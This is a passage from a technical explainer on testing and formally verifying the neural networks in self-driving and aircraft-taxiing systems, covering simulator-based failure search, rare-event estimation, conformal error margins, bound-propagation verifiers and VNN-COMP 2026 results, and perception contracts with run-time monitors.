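The result also depends on the simulator. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, two driving systems that research vehicles use on real roads. Each system had a detailed simulator with realistic physics and a fast one with simplified physics. For Autoware Mini, the fast simulator also skipped perception and supplied the true positions of obstacles. FrenetiX generates many candidate trajectories and picks one, so its planner is not a learned policy, but the method needs only inputs and outputs and would work the same way on a learned policy.

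In an initial run of 592 scenarios, the fast and detailed simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result for 62% to 79% of scenarios, depending on the driving system. Most of these matches were scenarios where the car did not fail. At most about a quarter of the failures in the detailed simulator also appeared in the fast one.

They then trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the simulators would agree. During the search, SimFusion used the fast simulator when the predicted probability of agreement was above 80%, and the detailed one otherwise. An evolutionary algorithm kept the most dangerous scenarios, combined their parameters and made small random changes. In the emergency-braking scenario, it varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian started to cross. A test counted as a failure if the car came within a metre of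 the pedestrian while still moving.

The researchers ran each search six times, with a time limit of 2.5 to 6 hours, and checked the reported failures in the detailed simulator. These are the average numbers of confirmed failures per run:

| Search method | Emergency braking | Car cutting in | Highway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
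| Detailed simulator, skipping scenarios with predictable scores | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

SimFusion found about twice as many failures as testing with the detailed simulator alone, and used that simulator 31% less often. Collecting the training data for the classifier took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini, but SimFusion could reuse the classifier in every run.

An evolutionary search is designed to produce variations on failures it has already found, so these counts are not failure rates. When the researchers grouped similar emergency-braking failures, SimFusion had found failures in 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone, so it was finding more kinds of failure as well as more variations.

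The cut-in results show that a clean test record can be misleading. Using only the fast simulator, the search ran 3,675 tests over six runs without finding one failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. With the detailed simulator, it found 772 failures in the same total time. SimFusion has a milder version of this problem. In a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking cases and 16% of the lane changes failed when rerun in the detailed one. Comparing two simulators also cannot measure how much both leave out.

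### Estimating the rate of rare failures

Falsification may return a failure that would almost never happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. It treats everything the car does not control, such as sensor noise and pedestrians' movements, as a series of disturbances $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ with known probabilities. A search algorithm, often reinforcement learning, chooses the disturbances and tries to maximise

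$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to the car failing}$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of each disturbance given those before it. Suppose a car crashes if its detector misses a pedestrian in ten successive frames, or if a child runs out from behind a van at the worst moment. If each miss has a probability of 1% and the misses are independent, the first crash has a probability of $10^{-20}$. If the child's run has a probability of one in a million, the search will favour it by a huge margin. But a detector that misses someone in one frame will often miss them in the next frame too, so the assumption of independence could hide the more common crash.

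Importance sampling estimates how often failures happen by testing hard conditions more often and then correcting for it. Say one trip in 1,000 is foggy, and a car fails on 1% of foggy trips and on no others. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000, so random testing would take 100,000 trips on average to find a single failure. Engineers could instead simulate 2,000 trips, half of them in fog, and expect about ten failures. Fog is 500 times as common in these tests as on the road, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure, and the estimate comes out at one in 100,000 again. In general, if $p(x)$ is the probability of scene $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ is its probability in the tests, the estimate is

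$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\text{failed tests } i} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The reduction in testing depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. If the car also fails on flooded roads and the tests hardly ever include them, the estimate will probably be too low, and the results won't show the error. Engineers also need to know how common fog is, because if they are wrong by a factor of two, the estimate will be too.

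### Putting a margin around a prediction

Conformal prediction turns test errors into a margin around each new output. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and engineers have 99 images with measured distances that they did not use in training. They calculate the error on each image, sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th. If it is 3 metres, they give every future estimate a margin of plus or minus 3 metres. For a new image, the true distance lies within this margin with at least 95% probability.

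The proof uses only the ranking of the errors, so the network can be arbitrarily complicated and the errors can follow any distribution. The proof assumes that the 99 old images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and in that case it can't exceed the 95th smallest of the old errors. With $n$ test images and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, engineers take the error with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

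Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a car. It fails if the test images come from Phoenix in summer and the new image comes from a snowy street, or if the planner steers the car into positions that were rare in the test data. The 95% is also an average over all images. If a tenth of them show night scenes, the margin could hold for 99% of daytime images but only 59% of night-time ones.

An error margin that holds for 95% of single images can't be relied on for a whole drive, because at ten images per second it fails every two seconds on average. Engineers can instead treat each drive as one example and use its largest error, which gives a margin that holds throughout a new drive with 95% probability. This takes 99 drives instead of 99 images, and the old drives may no longer be representative if the planner changes. Even so, it is one of the few ways to get an error bound that can replace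 a perception network in a proof.

### Rules for when a detector fails

A list of failures is more useful if engineers can find what the failures have in common. Kim and colleagues did this for SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects cars, after training it on 10,000 images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They wrote four Scenic programs and used each to generate 950 scenes for learning rules and another 950 for checking them. The game supplied the correct answers, and they labelled the network's output on each image as correct or incorrect using a score that counts both missed cars and false detections.

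The rules refer to features of the scene, such as the time, the weather and each car's model, colour, position and heading. Kim and colleagues learned them in two ways. A decision tree repeatedly splits the scenes by a single feature until each group contains mostly successes or mostly failures. The anchors method starts from a single scene and looks for a short list of conditions under which the result almost always stays the same. Running the game for every query would have been slow, so they applied anchors to a simpler model that predicted from the features whether SqueezeDet would succeed. To check the failure rules, they generated 500 new scenes that satisfied each rule and ran the real detector on them.

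The paper's headline result for successes, a rise in correct detections from 65.3% to 89.4%, used activations from inside the network. The table gives the best results from outputs alone, as the share of images on which the detector failed:

| Scenario | All scenes | Scenes matching the best success rule | Scenes matching the best failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a traffic island | 34.7% | 15.7% | 87.2% |
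| One car partly hiding another | 27.7% | 18.9% | 41.8% |
| Cars merging, with glare from the rising sun | 38.3% | 21.3% | 83.4% |
| Car changing lanes abruptly | 10.4% | 5.0% | 57.3% |

In the traffic-island scenario, the best failure rule covered a particular model of car less than 8.84 metres away on one side of the scene. Surprisingly, nearby cars were harder to detect, which an engineer might not have thought to test. In the merging scenario, the rule combined neutral weather, a time before 8:00, the heading of one car and a low level of red in another car's colour. The early hour fits the glare, but the colour's role is harder to explain and may be specific to the game.

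The failure rules also missed most failures, and some rules matched none in the test set. A scene that matches no failure rule may therefore still be dangerous. The camera's position was fixed in every scenario, so a rule about coordinates may not hold on another street. The game inserted pedestrians that the researchers could not control, and the detector often misclassified them as cars.

Engineers can use such rules to decide which images to collect for retraining. The rules would be harder to use as a warning system on the road, because the car can check the time but not whether an undetected vehicle is less than 8.84 metres away.

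### Is a statistical bound a guarantee?

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that testing alone cannot rule out unsafe behaviour under rare conditions. If a planner fails in one scene in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss the failure.

If engineers drew the tests at random from the conditions of use, a clean test record supports the $3/n$ bound on the failure rate, which is a theorem. The theorem has assumptions, as do proofs about networks, which hold only for inputs in the stated set $X$. A clean record from falsification supports no such bound, because the search selects the tests and may miss the inputs that cause failures. Engineers can combine the two methods by searching for failures first, fixing what they find, and then running fresh random tests on the final version.

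Whether the bound is good enough depends on how often people use the system. A failure rate of one in a million miles would still allow about four failures a week in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. The bound also doesn't hold against an attacker, who would look for bad inputs rather than choose scenes at random.

A test result could also cover nearby untested inputs if engineers knew how quickly the output can change. Zhao and colleagues imagine giving each tested scenario a "coverage volume", so that enough successful tests would fill the whole space, but they only assume that people could agree on its size. For the one-unit planner, the size can be calculated from the formula. The planner's output changes by at most 1 for each metre per second of speed and by at most 0.25 for each metre of distance. At 12 metres per second and 10 metres, it returns a deceleration of 9.5, so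 this one test proves that the output is at least 8.25 whenever the speed is within 1 metre per second of 12 and the distance is within 1 metre of 10. These limits come from the weights, so no number of tests alone could establish them for certain.

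## What can be proved when the weights are known?

With the weights, a verifier can calculate bounds on the output over a whole set of inputs instead of testing samples from it. We did this by hand for the one-unit braking planner. Current tools do it automatically for networks with millions of weights, in one case 138 million. But their proofs about camera images usually cover only changes too small for a person to notice.

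### Bounding a network with two ReLUs

The main techniques can be seen in a network with a single input:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2$$

When $x$ is below 1, only the first ReLU is active and $y$ equals $x$. When $x$ is above 1, both are active and $y$ stays at 1, like a brake command that levels off at its maximum. The true range of $y$ is therefore 0 to 1. Let the specification be that $y$ never exceeds 1.2.

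Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification, because they don't account for the fact that the first ReLU can reach 2 only when the second is at 1.

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on $x$. The first ReLU is always active in this range, so it equals $x$. The second is unstable, meaning that it is active for some inputs and inactive for others, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

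$$\alpha (x-1) \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) \;\le\; \tfrac{x}{2}$$

The lower line can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Substituting both lines into the formula for $y$ gives

$$\tfrac{x}{2} \;\le\; y \;\le\; x - \alpha (x-1)$$

The left side is never below 0. The right side is largest at $x = 2$, where it equals $2 - \alpha$. A slope of $\alpha = 0$ gives an upper bound of 2, no better than before, while $\alpha = 1$ gives a bound of 1 and proves the specification. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best one without losing soundness. Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, the most successful current verifier, does this with gradient ascent, which adjusts the slopes in small steps that tighten the bound.

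In a deeper network, the verifier encloses every unstable ReLU in this way and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until the output has bounds that are linear in the pixels. It can then compute the maximum of a linear bound over a box of pixel values in one pass. This method is called bound propagation.

Other verifiers use zonotopes, which are shapes with a centre and a list of directions in which a point may move by a limited amount. In the example, $x = 1 + e$ with $e$ between −1 and 1, and a standard enclosure of the second ReLU is $e/2 + 1/4$, plus or minus $1/4$. This bounds $y$ between 0 and 1.5, which is tighter than the interval bound but still fails to prove the specification. According to *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), weighted sums turn one zonotope into another exactly, so all the looseness comes from the nonlinear steps. Each unstable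 ReLU adds a direction to the list, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that tools can limit the list's length to save time, which makes the result less precise.

### Splitting into cases

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem. Splitting the input range at $x = 1$ leaves two pieces without an unstable ReLU. The output is $y = x$ on the left piece and $y = 1$ on the right, and the linear bounds are exact on both, whatever slope the verifier started with. Interval arithmetic would still give 0 to 2 on the right piece, so splitting works much better with linear bounds than with interval arithmetic.

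Cutting the input range is practical when a network has only a few inputs. Cutting each of five ranges into ten parts makes 100,000 boxes, which a computer can manage, but halving the range of every pixel value in a small image creates far too many. For images, verifiers usually split on a ReLU instead, treating its active and inactive states as separate cases.

In the example, the active case gives $y = 1$ immediately. The inactive case gives $y = x$, and since the input box still runs up to 2, the bound would be 2 again. The verifier has to use the fact that the second ReLU is inactive only when $x \le 1$. In that case $1 - x$ is not negative, so adding a multiple of it cannot make an upper bound wrong:

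$$y \;\le\; x + \beta (1-x), \qquad \beta \ge 0$$

With $\beta = 1$ the right side is 1 for every $x$. The verifier optimises $\beta$ along with the slopes, which is why the name α,β-CROWN includes a β.

Branch and bound repeats these steps, bounding the output, discarding the cases it has proved and splitting the rest. With enough time this settles any property of a ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with every unstable unit, as expected for an NP-complete problem. Much of the progress consists of reducing the number of cases. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a new method for α,β-CROWN cut the total running time by over half on one set of control problems by removing parts of the input region already proved safe.

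### The 2026 competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP is the best guide to what these tools can do. In 2026 its organisers ran 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with a total of 3,373 problems, called instances. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got nothing for "unknown" and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received a score of 100 and the others were scored in proportion, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

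α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points and settled 3,164 instances, or 94%. These are the results for five of the tools:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Total | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

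SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample, tries linear bounds with optimised slopes, and stops if neither works. It found most of the counterexamples but only about a quarter as many proofs as the winner. Part of the difference is due to branch and bound, which SuperSimple does not use. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, and some benchmark designers had removed the images that simple linear bounds could handle.

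Second place went to vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It mostly combines known techniques, but it scored 2,278.6, well ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6, and overtook tools that research groups had been entering for years. One unnoticed bug can make a verifier's proofs worthless, which is a concern when a language model writes the code. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the regular track, which is good evidence that it works, but test results don't prove that its code is correct.

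The 94% does not measure the share of real-world properties a verifier can settle. Researchers propose the benchmarks with current tools in mind, and almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters.

### What do the weights add to black-box search?

One competing tool, SobolBox, used only the network's inputs and outputs. It spreads test points evenly over the input set, then runs optimisers from the most promising ones. On the 11 benchmarks it entered, which contain 1,794 instances, SobolBox answered 559 and found 355 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN answered 1,791 and found 827.

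Nearly all the difference in counterexamples comes from safeNLP, where SobolBox found 203 and α,β-CROWN found 662. On the other ten benchmarks, SobolBox found 152 and α,β-CROWN found 165, so black-box search did almost as well. The safeNLP instances had a time limit of only 20 seconds, but SuperSimple found all 662 on the same kind of machine. SuperSimple uses the weights to calculate the direction in which a small input change moves the output most, so it needs far fewer attempts when there are 30 inputs to vary.

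The weights matter much more for proofs. α,β-CROWN proved 964 properties on these benchmarks. SobolBox reported that 204 properties hold, but its developer calls these answers high-confidence and unsound because they rest on the most extreme outputs that the search found.

### How much do the proofs cover?

Most benchmarks for image networks are about local robustness, another name for pointwise robustness. Interest in this property goes back to the discovery, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) credits to Szegedy and colleagues, that even very accurate networks can fail when someone changes an image imperceptibly. These are α,β-CROWN's results on four image benchmarks and on ACAS Xu:

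| Benchmark | Network | Permitted changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels | Bounded changes to pixel values | 66 of 72 proved |
| ViT | Vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Each pixel value by 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 proved |
| MetaRoom | Classifiers for images of 32 by 56 pixels | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.00001 metres | 93 of 100 proved, 6 refuted |
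| VGG16 | Image classifier with 138 million parameters | From a single pixel to all 150,528 input values | 18 of 18 proved |
| ACAS Xu | 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 of 186 proved, 47 refuted |

The competition's version of YOLO uses a much smaller network than the original. Its images have 2,704 pixels, while a 1000 by 600 camera image has 600,000. The property requires only that at least one box still marks the same object with enough confidence. The transformers have two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered test images correctly.

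The MetaRoom proofs cover camera movement, which makes them closer to what a robot needs than proofs about arbitrary pixel noise. But the movement they cover is 0.00001 metres, or a hundredth of a millimetre, and a car at 15 metres per second travels that far in less than a millionth of a second.

The VGG16 results show that large networks can sometimes be verified. If only a few pixels change slightly, the verifier can often prove that most ReLUs stay active or stay inactive for all permitted inputs. The network is then close to linear on those inputs, and few cases remain to split. The difficulty of a proof depends largely on how many ReLUs the permitted changes can switch on or off, and this number grows with the size of the changes as well as the size of the network.

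ACAS Xu, by contrast, combines a small network with large input sets. Its five inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so a range of inputs describes a whole class of encounters. Three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN needed less than three seconds for most of them. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some took days and some runs never finished. The properties people have written down for a planner of this size and kind are now easy to check.

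### Certified accuracy

A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The training method penalised loose bounds as well as wrong answers, to make the networks easier to verify. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

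| Permitted change per value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The gap in the first row is 17.5 percentage points. Timeouts account for 6.6 of them, and the other 10.9 are images for which a permitted change to the image alters the network's answer. The wide network may look less robust in the second row only because of the time limit. If it turned out to be robust on all the unsettled images, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower one.

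Protecting a network against larger changes makes it much less accurate, though even changes of 8/255 are hard to see. The networks in the last two rows misclassify more than 40% of unaltered photographs, which no carmaker could accept in a detector.

### Properties closer to the task

A robot can usually tolerate errors from its perception network if they are small enough for the next step. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies a property of this kind for a network that finds 23 points on a parked aircraft. Another program uses those points to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. The loosest setting allowed errors of up to 10 degrees in rotation and 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes.

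The method first encloses all the outputs the network can produce in a zonotope. A solver then looks for an output in the zonotope that would put the points outside the tolerance. If there is none, the network is robust. Otherwise, the result is "unknown", because the zonotope also contains outputs that the network never produces. Checking all 23 points together helped greatly, because the estimated position depends on their combined effect. An earlier method that checked each point separately proved nothing once the tolerance was halved.

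Some of the tests pasted a person or vehicle into the background. With one object added, the results were as follows, where testing means that 100 random images from the input set all passed:

| Tolerance, as a share of the loosest setting | Passed testing | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 of 200 | 199 of 200 |
| 50% | 198 of 198 | 196 of 198 |
| 20% | 190 of 190 | 136 of 190 |
| 10% | 86 of 97 | 10 of 97 |

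Nearly all the proofs fail when the allowed error is cut to a tenth of the loosest setting, which is 0.4 metres sideways and 2 metres along the third axis. Luo and Liu attribute this to the looseness of the zonotope. Some images that passed testing may also have real failures that 100 samples missed. Luo and Liu found similar rates for global changes, where they allowed brightness to shift by one or two levels out of 256.

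The input set contains every blend of the original image and the image with the added object, so it includes half-transparent vehicles, which don't occur at airports, but not the same vehicle a few pixels further to the left.

### From one decision to a whole journey

The competition's proofs mostly concern a single decision. Marzari and colleagues describe two main ways to extend them to a closed loop. A verifier can calculate the reachable set after one step, use it as the input set for the next step, and continue. The calculated set gets looser with each step, so after many steps it may include a crash that cannot happen. A verifier can instead find a certificate, such as the set of safe states that the one-unit planner never leaves. It only has to prove that a single step from any state in the set stays in the set, because the same proof then applies to every later step.

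Researchers now train networks to serve as certificates and then verify them. In the cersyve benchmark, each instance combines the controller, the equations of motion and the learned certificate into one network, and the verifier has to check all states within fixed limits. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. The systems have only two to six state variables and no camera. α,β-CROWN also settled all 80 instances of a benchmark on the stability of a simulated drone. In that benchmark, a small network replaces the drone's equations of motion, so the proofs would apply to a real drone only if the network were accurate enough.

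The proofs are short, but finding a certificate is hard for a system with many variables. Marzari and colleagues point out that a learned certificate also creates a new verification problem. Some benchmarks include images by placing an image generator before the controller, which limits the proof as a renderer would.

### Can anyone trust the verifier?

A verifier is a program and may have bugs. The competition's rules put the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation, which must supply an input the organisers can run. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample.

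On the transformer benchmark, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123 of the 200 instances, vibecheck for 111, and a tool called ACT for all 200, which earned it full marks. ACT's result may be correct, but on CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, it proved only 35 instances, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127, and it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The transformer benchmark's creators had removed nearly all the images for which a search could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

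Two other benchmarks are better at this. One contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, and α,β-CROWN received its only regular-track penalty on it. The other encodes 3-SAT problems whose answers the organisers know in advance, and α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and two other tools solved all 100.

Rounding is a subtler problem. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps. In the common 32-bit format, $(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216$ comes out as 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting first gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that verifiers described as sound are sound only for an ideal network with exact arithmetic, not for the network that runs in the car. Rounding will rarely matter if a proof leaves a comfortable margin, but it can matter when the output comes close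 to the limit or if someone builds a network to exploit it.

Few tools fully account for rounding. PyRAT accounts for it when it runs on an ordinary processor. Programs that verify the network's code could also do so, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that they do not scale well to large networks and seem to give many wrong results in some settings.

The competition had to change its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples whose inputs were slightly outside the allowed limits, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet the specification exactly. If the counterexample's output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had proved the property. A longer-term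 goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that a simpler program can check in full.

### Larger models

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Standard bound-propagation programs keep all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts the α,β-CROWN software to spread them over several.

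Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent driving models, are also harder to bound than ReLU networks because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, valid linear lower bounds for $ab$ include 0 and $a + b - 1$. At $a = b = 0.5$, both bounds give 0, although the product is 0.25, and errors like this add up over many multiplications. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose families of adjustable linear bounds for these products, much like the adjustable slope for a ReLU.

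*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method aims to certify that the model's most likely next word stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. At the largest change tested, 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. It multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54%, but random sampling showed that some certificates were wrong. Sampling found no wrong certificates at a factor of 2, which is encouraging but does not prove the method sound.

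More methods for large models are being developed, including ZonoGPT, which the team behind NeuralSAT has proposed for verifying large GPT models. But Alpamayo 2 Super, the driving model with published weights, has more than 270 times as many parameters as GPT-2. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness, so engineers should expect more "unknown" results as models grow.

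### Proofs that explain nothing

A verifier uses every weight, but its proof is a list of cases, slopes and inequalities. It may split the proof into cases based on a particular unit because that tightens the bound, whether or not the unit has anything to do with pedestrians. Researchers have begun to use verifiers to check explanations of networks, but someone has to propose the explanation first.

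How hard a proof is also depends on how the network happens to be written. ReluSplitter, the program behind another of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable ReLUs. Something similar is possible in the example at the start of this section. For $x$ between 0 and 2, the first ReLU equals $x$, and so does this expression:

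$$1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The new version behaves the same but has two unstable units in place of a stable one, so a verifier may need to check more cases.

A verified network can still be a black box by the stricter definition of a white box. A successful run on the YOLO benchmark proves that at least one bounding box will still mark the object under every permitted change, but it does not show whether the network recognises the object by its outline or by the background.

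## Can a perception network be replaced by a simpler model for the proof?

Engineers can often prove something about a whole journey by replacing the perception network with a simpler model, called a surrogate. Calculations on the network's own weights rarely achieve this when the input is a camera image. Most surrogates replace the camera as well as the network. They take the true state of the world, such as the distance to a stopped vehicle, and return the estimates that the planner might receive, so the proof doesn't involve images. The proof applies to the real car only if the surrogate allows for everything the real camera and network do, and so far researchers have mostly used tests to support that assumption.

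### Contracts

One option is to leave the network out of the proof and use the rest of the system to calculate a condition on the network's outputs that guarantees the whole system is safe. This condition is called a contract.

For the one-unit braking planner, we can work out a contract by hand. Let $\hat d$ be the network's estimate of the distance $d$, so that the planner brakes at $\max(0,\, v - 0.25\,\hat d)$. The car is safe as long as its margin $w = 0.5\,d - v$ never becomes negative. If the margin shrinks to zero while the car is braking, its rate of change at that moment is

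$$w' = 0.25\,(d - \hat d)$$

The margin therefore can't become negative if the network never overestimates the distance. Underestimates are harmless, since they only make the car brake harder.

This contract is stricter than necessary, because a slow car that is still far away has time to recover from an overestimate. The weakest assumption is the contract that allows exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the system safe. A stricter contract might reject a perception network that is good enough.

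### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates weakest assumptions for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its perception network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers. It estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees its heading is off. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

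The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states. In the coarsest version, the position is left, centre or right, the heading is left, straight or right, and the controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. They first checked that the system is safe with perfect perception. Then they let the perception estimates take any value, marked the states that break a requirement, and worked backwards to find every estimate that could lead to such a state. The weakest assumption excludes exactly those estimates.

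For example, if the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centre line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, so the network can safely return any of them. One is correct, one wrongly puts the aircraft near the centre line, and one wrongly has it pointing straight ahead. A conventional accuracy test would count the last two as errors, although neither endangers the aircraft.

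The method also works with finer divisions of the position. These are the results for the version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates:

| Position intervals | Possible estimates | States in the controller and aircraft model | States in the assumption | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 31 | 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 |

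The network's size doesn't affect these times, because the calculation never uses the network. But someone still has to show that the camera and network satisfy the contract, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of this infeasible.

The proposed alternative is a run-time monitor, a small program that checks the network's estimates and aborts when they violate the assumption. The monitor never receives the aircraft's true position. It calculates the position from a known starting point, which is possible because in this model the estimates determine the commands and the commands determine the motion. This makes the guarantee weaker than it looks, because if wind or a slippery surface moves the real aircraft in a way the model excludes, the monitor will calculate the wrong position and may accept a dangerous estimate.

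The monitor may also interrupt the aircraft too often. The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and used its error rates to calculate how soon a violation would occur. In the published model, the network places an aircraft that is left of centre in the central band 68% of the time. For both versions of the network they tested, the probability of a violation approached 1 as the journey got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. So the monitor would stop any aircraft that taxied for long enough.

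### A contract inside the network

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied an Audi network that turns a camera image into the car's next waypoint and heading. They treated the early layers as unknown and verified only the last few.

The proof needs limits on the values that enter those last layers. The researchers ran the network on its training data, from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, and recorded the range of each value. If a value stayed between −0.1 and 0.6, for example, the proof covered that range, and a monitor would warn whenever the value left that range during driving. Recording each range separately often gave bounds too loose for a proof, so they also recorded the differences between neighbouring values.

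The researchers also had no formula for "the road bends to the right", so they trained a small extra network to recognise such roads from the same internal values. They then used the verifier to check whether this network could detect a right bend while the main network steered the wrong way. The verifier proved that the main network never steers far to the left when the road bends right. It couldn't prove that the main network never steers straight on such roads, and the researchers suspect that it sometimes does.

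With this monitor, the proof covers even an unfamiliar image if the internal values it produces stay within the recorded ranges. The extra network is the weak point, because if it fails to recognise a bend, the proof doesn't apply to that image and the monitor raises no warning.

### Error bounds fitted to data

Engineers can also describe the network's errors directly, as in the earlier surrogate "the true distance, plus or minus three metres". At each step, the verifier accounts for every estimate in this range.

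The one-unit planner fails with this surrogate because some of the estimates are too high. A simple fix is to subtract three metres from each estimate before the planner receives it. The planner then never receives an overestimate, so the contract holds, and the car stays clear of the vehicle from the same starting speeds and distances as with perfect perception. However, the car may stop up to six metres too early.

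A single error bound for all situations is often too crude, since a network may be accurate at 10 metres and poor at 60, or its estimates may be consistently too high in one region. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues therefore divided the possible positions and headings of a vehicle into cells. For each cell, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's average estimate from the true value, which captures any consistent bias. They then allowed a margin of error around this prediction.

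The safety requirement determined the size of the margin. For each cell, a solver found the largest margin that still lets the controller keep the vehicle from drifting further off course in the next step. The surrogate is therefore safe by construction, and a standard tool for checking C programs confirmed this for the controller's code. The data served only to measure how often the real network's estimates fell within the margin.

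One test used a simulated electric car that finds its lane with the LaneNet network. The cells covered positions within 1.2 metres of the lane's centre and headings within 15 degrees. With the finest of three grids, several cells had over 90% of the estimates within the margin. The match also improved when the researchers tested only on two-lane roads, because the network's estimates varied less.

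For a car that takes ten pictures a second, a 90% match still means about one mismatch a second on average. The match was far worse near the centre of the lane. Hsieh and colleagues had required that the car's tracking error never increase, which leaves no margin when that error is already zero, because any mistake by the network increases it. They note that this matters less because the car is then where it should be. A requirement that allowed small errors near the centre would probably fit the network better.

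They also warn against reading the match rate as the probability that the car is safe, because it depends on which positions and conditions the testers chose, and they had chosen them uniformly. An engineer can read this kind of surrogate, though, and learn from a cell's formula that the network tends to place the car too far to the left there. A contract or an image generator would not show this.

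### Error rates and runs of misses

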